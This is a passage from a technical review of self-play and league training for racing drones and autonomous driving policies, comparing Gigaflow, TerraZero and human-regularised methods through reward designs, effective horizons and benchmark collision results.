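Geles and colleagues propose to remedy this with league play, in which one learning drone races against varied opponents. In 75% of cases, the opponents are earlier versions of the learner, with recent versions more likely. Otherwise they come from a fixed pool of 20 policies. Four of these ignore opponents, which exposes the learner to reckless flying. The other 16 come from the group that trained together and expose it to unfamiliar racing lines.

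A large simulated tournament compared the approaches. It drew 1,000 combinations of opponents from all the training methods and ran 64 four-drone races with each:

| Training method | Opponents in training | Average lap | Result in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 4.93 s | Failed to complete most races |
| Four learners together | The same three throughout | 5.02 s | Safer, but unreliable against unfamiliar opponents |
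| Self-play | Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | About 80% completion |
| League play | Earlier versions and the fixed pool | 4.96 s | Highest completion |

League play was both safer and faster than ordinary self-play, so exposure to reckless opponents did not simply make the drones more cautious. When drones raced identical copies of themselves, both methods had completion rates of roughly 90% with four drones. League play did better in more crowded races, although its completion rate fell to 56% with eight drones.

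Averaged over races with one to eight copies, the crash rate was 23.30% with league play and 77.99% for policies trained alone. This 70% reduction overstates the value of varied partners. The policies trained alone could not observe other drones, and their training never triggered the penalty for flying close to one, so the observations and the effective reward differed as well as the opponents. Ordinary self-play is a fairer baseline, and the difference between it and league play is smaller.

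A short horizon cannot explain the gap, because all the methods used the same discount factor. With γ = 0.985 and 50 decisions a second, the effective horizon is only 1.3 seconds. The drones could still learn to avoid collisions because a collision usually follows a bad move within a second or so.

### From racing to roads

The drone policies trained alone won the largest share of races, despite crashing often. A drone that never gives way benefits when its opponents yield. Aggressive driving could likewise succeed in cautious traffic, and a policy trained only among cautious drivers might learn to exploit them.

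The reward for being ahead was not the main source of pressure in these races, since holding one place higher throughout a 16-second race with four drones earned about 2 points, as much as two metres of progress. A smaller penalty for flying close to opponents led to faster laps but more crashes, so varied opponents do not remove the need to balance speed against safety.

The definition of safe flying does not apply to roads. Drones are penalised for closeness only when they are within 20 centimetres of each other, so two that pass 25 centimetres apart count as flying safely. A car that left so little room would be driving aggressively. Racing drones also have no lanes, priority rules or passengers, and they do not need an opponent to open a gap before they can continue.

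Some of the skill transferred to a human opponent, although the policies had trained only against software. In four real races between three league-trained drones and Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, the drones averaged 91.67% completion and Schaepper 58.33%. No drone hit Schaepper's in those races, though there was one contact in five one-against-one races. Schaepper flew from an onboard camera, while the learned policies received every drone's position from a motion-capture system, so the results are weak evidence of whose judgement was better.

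### Selfish drivers with different priorities

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test of self-play for driving, which takes another approach to variety. One neural network controlled up to 150 vehicles at a time as they drove to random destinations on synthetic maps. The researchers built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train the policy over 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. This took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

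Each vehicle maximises only its own reward. No term counts another driver's delay or braking, so its social value orientation is 0°. The vehicles differ because the simulator draws new reward weights for each one at the start of an episode:

| Reward term | Size | Effect of varying the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal or waypoint | +1 | Fixed |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), minus 0.1 for each m/s of speed | Careless to cautious drivers |
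| Crossing a stop line at red | −(0 to 1) | Some drivers often run red lights |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −(0 to 0.1) for each limit exceeded | Rough to smooth drivers |
| Moving forwards | +0.0025 a second above 2.5 m/s | Fixed |

The network receives the reward weights of the vehicle it controls but not those of the vehicles around it. A driver about to cut in therefore can't tell whether the follower is cautious or careless. After training, the designers can choose cautious reward weights for the car they deploy, even though it trained among many aggressive drivers.

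They also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of vehicles occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. The affected vehicles receive no warning, and the training algorithm discards their experience so that the network does not learn from it. The stated aim is a defensive driver that can stay safe without other drivers' cooperation.

A few inattentive followers can change whether a cut-in is worthwhile under this reward. Suppose a cut-in at 10 m/s gets a car to its goal in five seconds instead of 7.5, and a crash ends the drive. If only the goal and the crash affect the reward, the most careless driver should accept a crash risk of up to about 0.4%, and the most cautious one only about 0.16%. If 1% of followers fail to see the car, a cut-in that relies on the follower braking is a bad choice for both drivers.

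Random reward weights do not guarantee that private conventions disappear. Sisask and colleagues also varied their drivers' collision penalty, and the cars still settled on an unlawful order of priority at the side road. If every type of driver follows the same convention, mixing the types does not expose it.

### Learning to merge at a bottleneck

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy at different stages of training in a scene where an obstruction closes all but one lane of a motorway. They ran the scene 100 times at each stage and recorded which cars got past:

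| Training steps | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| 100 million | Drove out of their lanes and crashed |
| 1 billion | Avoided collisions, but only cars on the right got through |
| 5 billion | Began to merge, but cars in the leftmost lane usually failed |
| 10 billion | Sometimes merged from the leftmost lane |
| 100 billion | All got through reliably, without incidents |

The cars took a trillion steps to master a harder scene, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights. At a billion steps, they had not yet learned to merge across several lanes, but cars with the same kind of reward did so later. A study that stopped at a billion steps might have wrongly concluded that selfish drivers cannot share a bottleneck.

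The result supports the earlier finding that self-interest does not have to produce disorder. But the same policy controlled every car, so the test cannot detect overfitting to training partners. The results also do not show how the cars on the left got in. They may have waited for an opening or forced other cars to brake, and the test would count either as success.

The bottleneck results are also consistent with the policy's very long horizon. Gigaflow's hyperparameter table lists γ = 0.999, and each training step lasts 0.3 seconds, so the effective horizon is 0.3/(1 − 0.999) = 300 seconds. A car that blocks the bottleneck and gets stuck there loses later reward that still has substantial weight in its return.

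Such a long horizon normally makes learning noisy. Training on a very large amount of experience partly offset this. The training algorithm also discarded the roughly 80% of samples whose results were close to the critic's predictions, which more than doubled the speed of training and focused it on surprising events. The advantage estimates place most of their weight on about six seconds of driving, so most of the information about later rewards has to come from the critic.

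### Impatience at red lights

Even with a horizon of 300 seconds, discounting favours drivers that hurry, because reaching a goal later earns less reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this the "impatient nature of discounted reward maximization". It can make running a red light worthwhile even for a driver that is penalised for it.

Suppose a car's goals lie just beyond a red light, and it could cross safely. Waiting t seconds multiplies the value of those goals by 0.999^(t/0.3). If that loss is greater than the driver's penalty for crossing, the car should go. Since the penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can calculate the share of drivers for whom running the light pays:

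| Length of wait | Value lost per goal | Drivers who should go, one goal ahead | Drivers who should go, four goals ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.03 | 3% | 13% |
| 60 s | 0.18 | 18% | 73% |
| 120 s | 0.33 | 33% | 100% |

The designers therefore limited red lights in training to 10 seconds. With waits this short, drivers with a substantial red-light penalty have no incentive to cross. If the lights had been longer, many of the same drivers would have learned to run them.

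The designers found that the trained car waited even at traffic lights that lasted much longer than normal. They attribute this to the car being reactive. Its network has no memory, so it cannot track how long it has been waiting, and each moment at the light looks much like the one before.

They made a second change for the same reason. Each moving car receives a small time penalty, which encourages it to finish its journey, but a stationary car receives none. According to the designers, this makes cars more willing to wait at lights and junctions. At the published weight, a car would have lost only 0.0015 points by waiting for a minute, so the direct effect must be small. Discounting reduces the value of each goal by 0.18 points over the same minute, so limiting the red lights probably mattered much more.

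Lane changes create a similar incentive, because a car waiting for a gap loses value every second, just as it does at a light. The designers' 10-second limit works only for delays they can control, which excludes a queue in the next lane.

### Gigaflow's drivers among unfamiliar traffic

Gigaflow's most striking safety figure comes from traffic made up entirely of its own drivers, which averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The test used a cautious setting for every driver and left out the random disturbances added in training, so this was about the easiest traffic the policy could meet.

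Tests with other traffic models are more informative about partner overfitting. In nuPlan, where the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 and attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who could not react, and two to other vehicles running red lights.

They also tested the policy in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded scenes from Waymo's cars. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. More than half of the collisions were unavoidable because of how other simulated cars behaved, such as swerving straight into the policy's car.

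These results are good evidence that the policy does not depend heavily on its training partners to avoid crashes, but weaker evidence about aggression. The scenes in these two simulators last only 8 to 14 seconds, and the designers assigned the blame themselves. A following car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model also brakes when another car cuts in, so a possible crash becomes a delay, which the collision count leaves out. In Waymax, the policy drove about 7% further in total than the human drivers had in the same scenes, which could reflect more assertive driving or just a different choice of speed.

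### A shorter horizon and scripted traffic

*TerraZero* describes a 2026 system that uses much of Gigaflow's reward, including the randomised collision weight, but adds drivers that do not learn. Some follow the Intelligent Driver Model in a default, assertive or cautious mode, and may switch modes during an episode. Others use a planner that compares several possible paths. The traffic also includes jaywalking pedestrians, parked vehicles, crashed cars and roadworks. The system uses this mixture partly because a policy trained only with copies of itself can settle into artificial, symmetrical behaviour.

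The two systems compare as follows. The benchmark scores come from nuPlan's standard test with reactive traffic:

| | Gigaflow | TerraZero |
|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes the reward counts | The driver's own | The driver's own |
| Learning partners | Copies with different weights and vehicles | Copies with different weights and vehicles |
| Other partners | Learned drivers made erratic | Scripted drivers and pedestrians |
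| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 | 3, plus 0.1 for each m/s |
| Effective horizon | 300 s | 10 s |
| Training maps | Synthetic | Real maps from nuPlan |
| Overall score | 93.8 | 94.19 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.4 | 99.02 |
| Time-to-collision within limits | 93.8 | 95.62 |
| Progress | 93.6 | 92.91 |

TerraZero has a short horizon because it uses γ = 0.99 and makes ten decisions a second. Waiting a minute at a red light therefore removes almost all the value of a goal on the other side. But a goal is worth 1 point and the penalty for running the light is at least 3, so waiting is still better unless several goals lie close together beyond the light. Gigaflow shortened the wait, whereas TerraZero's larger penalty makes the length of the wait almost irrelevant.

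The short horizon matters more for cut-ins. The table below gives the highest crash risk worth taking at 10 m/s to reach a goal 2.5 seconds sooner, using the same assumptions as before. In each cell, the first figure is for the most cautious driver and the second for the most careless:

| Time to goal after cutting in | Gigaflow's horizon | TerraZero's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.16% / 0.41% | 2.9% / 8.4% |
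| 30 s | 0.15% / 0.39% | 0.27% / 1.0% |
| 60 s | 0.14% / 0.37% | 0.01% / 0.05% |

When the reward comes on arrival, a short horizon gives a car little incentive to take risks far from its goal but a strong incentive just before it. On a motorway, late lane changes towards an exit happen in this final stretch.

TerraZero's good safety scores suggest that this incentive caused few collisions in the benchmark, although its designers could choose a cautious setting for the test. TerraZero trained on nuPlan's own maps and among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which also drives the other cars in the test. Gigaflow's policy was trained with neither, so TerraZero's small lead over it is not evidence that scripted partners work better than erratic ones.

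InterPlan, a harder benchmark, is a better test of interaction. It modifies nuPlan scenes to include roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers, overtaking with oncoming traffic, and lane changes in light, medium and dense traffic. TerraZero scored 70.87 out of 100 on the official set of 80 scenes. The best earlier system, a rule-based planner, scored 63.66, and another policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 42.1.

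On a larger set of 335 InterPlan scenes, TerraZero scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. Its main weakness in difficult traffic was therefore limited progress. The paper does not report separate scores for the lane-change scenes or measure how hard followers had to brake. It also notes that many test situations resemble those in training, so the high collision-avoidance score partly reflects practice with similar hazards.

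In a separate experiment, policies trained on different cities and datasets did almost equally well when tested on new ones. A policy trained only on American maps drove about as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training included Singapore. This suggests that the policy follows the direction of the lanes instead of memorising a side of the road. In the safety part of the experiment, the other cars replayed recorded movements and could not react, so the experiment is evidence against overfitting to maps but provides little evidence about overfitting to partners.

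### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Varied partners help a policy cope with strangers, but they do not teach it which conventions people use. Two other methods add a model of human driving to self-play. Human-regularised PPO, or HR-PPO, which Cornelisse and Vinitsky introduced in 2024, keeps the policy close to a model that imitates recorded drivers. SPACeR uses a larger pre-trained model of traffic as its reference. In outline, both methods maximise

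expected return − β × (difference between the policy and the human model),

where β sets the strength of the pull towards human behaviour. A common measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the policy often chooses actions that the human model considers unlikely.

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective multiplies the human odds of cutting in by e^(V/β), where V is how much more cutting in is worth than staying in lane. Suppose people would take a certain gap 1% of the time, and V is 3.0, as in the earlier example of a ten-second horizon. Staying close to the human model makes the manoeuvre less frequent, but the reward still favours it, so the policy cuts in 80% of the time at β = 0.5, 17% at β = 1 and 4% at β = 2.

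The method also copies people's bad habits. If human drivers take such gaps 20% of the time in heavy traffic, the policy at β = 1 takes them 83% of the time. The driving may still be aggressive, but the drivers behind would be more likely to expect it, which reduces the danger from private conventions.

*TerraZero* compares these methods on a Waymo benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The figures for the other methods come from the SPACeR paper. The comparison includes ordinary self-play with PPO and CAT-K, a method that trains directly on human driving. These are the results for vehicles:

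| Method | Use of human driving | Collision rate | Realism score | Distance from recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None in the training objective | 3.8% | 0.710 | 12.7 m |
| HR-PPO | Reference model | 4.4% | 0.716 | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | Reference model | 3.6% | 0.741 | 4.1 m |
| TerraZero | None | 0.6% | 0.740 | 6.1 m |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 6.0% | 0.766 | 1.5 m |

The last column gives the average error of the closest of several simulated attempts. SPACeR made the cars much more human-like than ordinary self-play, but its collision rate was almost the same. HR-PPO collided slightly more often than ordinary self-play and was only slightly more realistic. Direct imitation produced the most realistic traffic and the most collisions of the five. TerraZero used no recorded driving and had by far the fewest collisions. However, its simulator, reward and amount of training also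 differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of a human model.

The benchmark is also limited as a test of partner overfitting because each method controls all the vehicles in a scene, up to 128 road users at once, so its cars mostly meet others that follow the same policy. Cars that had learned their own convention about who yields could avoid one another perfectly in this test and still collide with human drivers. The realism score would reveal such a convention only if it made the cars move noticeably differently from the people in the recordings.
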